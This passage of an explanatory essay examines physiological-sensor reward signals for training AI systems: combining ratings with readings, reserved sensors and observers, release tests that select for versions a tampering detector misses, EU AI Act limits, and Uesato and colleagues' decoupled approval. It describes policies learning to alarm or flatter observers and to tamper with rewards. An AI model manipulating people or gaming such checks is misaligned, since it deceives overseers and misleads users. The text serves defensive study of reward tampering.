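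Designers can also ask observers for ratings, and how they combine these with the readings can change which response scores higher. Suppose a remark that knee pain can be a sign of bone cancer gets a rating of 0.1 and a reading of 0.9, while a helpful exercise gets a rating of 0.6 and a reading of 0.3. Adding the two numbers puts the remark ahead, 1.0 to 0.9, but using only the lower number puts the exercise ahead, 0.3 to 0.1.

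If the reward is the lower of the observers' rating and the sensor reading, a model can't earn a high reward by raising only one of them, but sound advice that excites nobody earns a low reward. A less strict option is to use the ratings as the reward and have someone review answers where the sensor reading disagrees strongly. Both methods take more of the observers' time, which the sensor was partly meant to save, and neither catches flattery or reassurance that observers sincerely like.

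A sensor might improve the ratings even if nobody used its readings. *Factors Affecting Polygraph Examination Validity* describes experiments with a "bogus pipeline", a fake machine that people were told could measure their real attitudes. People attached to it were more willing to express prejudices that they hid on paper questionnaires. Raters who believed in a sensor might likewise stop inflating their scores to be polite. But the effect depends on that belief, so it could fade if raters discovered that they could fool the sensor. If the sensor didn't work, a designer would also have to deceive them.

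### Sensors and observers kept for checking

A designer can keep some sensors out of training and use them to test the finished policy. If the policy trained on skin conductance, for example, the designer could check whether breathing and brain waves also indicate approval. Polygraph research offers some support for this. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* recommends recording several responses because mental countermeasures affect skin conductance but apparently not breathing. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* cites an experiment in which physical countermeasures showed the same pattern.

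This is surprising, because people can control their breathing far more easily than their sweat glands. How involuntary a signal is may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it resists countermeasures. But countermeasures can't make a measure much less accurate if it revealed little to begin with. In Barland's experiment, breathing identified the hidden number on 19 percent of charts, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. The better of two skin resistance recordings identified it on 64 percent. A designer should first confirm that a reserved sensor can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

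Even a good second sensor may give the same misleading result as the first, because an alarming remark could change sweating, pulse and pupil size together. Testing a policy on observers kept out of training can reveal whether it has learned the habits of the people it trained on. Decoders often work poorly on new people, though, so some of these observers' time would be spent adjusting the decoder. Developers would still need to measure separately whether the advice helped.

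Any reserved check loses value with repeated use. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector only to decide whether to release a system, so that the policy never trains against it. But a designer who keeps training new versions until one passes is selecting for versions that the detector misses. If 20 versions all manipulate people and the detector has an independent 10 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one passes is 88 percent. The designer would need to limit the number of attempts or find a new check.

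### New recordings during training

Reward models let a designer train a policy without people having to keep wearing headsets. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* presents this as an advantage of its method, but it also means that nobody sees how people would respond to the policy's new behavior.

The designer can pause training at intervals, show the policy's latest answers to new observers, and compare their measured responses with the reward model's predictions. Recording responses to 500 answers at two a minute takes just over four hours, so ten checks take about 42 hours. A company can spare that, but it's a large part of the time the reward model was supposed to save.

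Many designers would then retrain the reward model on the new recordings. This corrects its mistakes about how people's bodies respond, but may make manipulation easier for the AI to learn. If alarming answers raise skin conductance, a more accurate reward model rewards them more reliably. Designers should therefore collect new judgements of the answers' quality along with the new recordings.

### Monitoring paid raters in the European Union

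This checking requires observers, and European law limits what an employer can infer from their bodies. The EU's AI Act prohibits using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

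The Act counts satisfaction as an emotion but not pain or fatigue, in a passage that DATUREX's *Recital 18* reprints. A company that used employees' skin conductance to infer their satisfaction with a chatbot's answers would therefore probably break the law. Error signals are less clear. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban covers emotions but apparently not intentions, and noticing a robot's mistake may not count as an emotion. Emotion recognition systems that the ban doesn't cover still count as high-risk under the Act. Designers could recruit volunteers outside a workplace instead, but regular recordings would then be harder to arrange.

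### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval to remove the reward for tampering without having to detect it. In each situation, the method works as follows:

1. The policy independently draws two possible actions, one to carry out and one to ask about.
2. It carries out the first.
3. A supervisor judges how good it would be to do the second, taking later consequences into account.
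4. Training makes the second action more or less likely, according to the supervisor's judgement.

Suppose a policy chooses honest work, which deserves a score of 1, as often as tampering, which deserves 0. Carrying out the tampering adds 5 to the next recorded score.

| Action carried out | Action judged | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Honest work | 1 |
| Honest work | Tampering | 0 |
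| Tampering | Honest work | 6 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 5 |

In ordinary training, the action judged is always the action carried out, so tampering scores 5 and honest work scores 1. With decoupled approval, all four rows are equally likely, so honest work averages 3.5 and tampering averages 2.5. Honest work leads by 1 point, the same as it would if scores weren't inflated, because tampering inflates the scores of both actions equally.

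The proof generalises this example. Let δ be the supervisor's true approval of the judged action k in situation s, and c the amount that tampering adds. The expression ∇log π(k|s) is the change in the policy's settings that makes k more likely. The average training step is then proportional to:

E[(δ + c) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k|s)]

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so increases in some are cancelled by decreases in others. This leaves only the true approval. We can average c separately only because the policy draws the two actions independently.

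Uesato and colleagues tested the method in their virtual world. The scores in the table are for collecting apples, not for moving the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards and the detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

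Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval. Because approval already takes later consequences into account, the agent needs to maximise only the next judgement, so it has no reason to set up chances to tamper later. Decoupling then lowered tampering from 18 percent to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. With a different learning method, decoupling lowered it from 26 to 12 percent. Each figure averages only two training runs, but the results varied little between runs.

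The approval came from a program that had already learned the task. A person in its place would have to judge actions that never happened, which is harder than judging results. The agents also took about 100 million steps to train. The proof assumes that the supervisor judges accurately and that tampering adds the same amount whichever action is being judged.

A bodily signal satisfies that last assumption only partly. If a soothing introduction on the screen lowers the baseline by 0.3, it might add 0.3 to the score of whatever answer the observer judges next. If the policy drew that answer independently, the added 0.3 cancels out on average. But a sensor can score an answer only after the observer has read it, and an alarming answer raises its own score. In the example above, this would be like adding 5 only when tampering is the action judged, so tampering would again win 5 to 1.

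Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing". They suspect decoupled approval could still work if the policy rarely chose these actions, but they haven't proved it. Observers who state a judgement can at least mark down a remark they recognise as alarming and unhelpful, so decoupled approval protects ratings better than it protects skin conductance readings.
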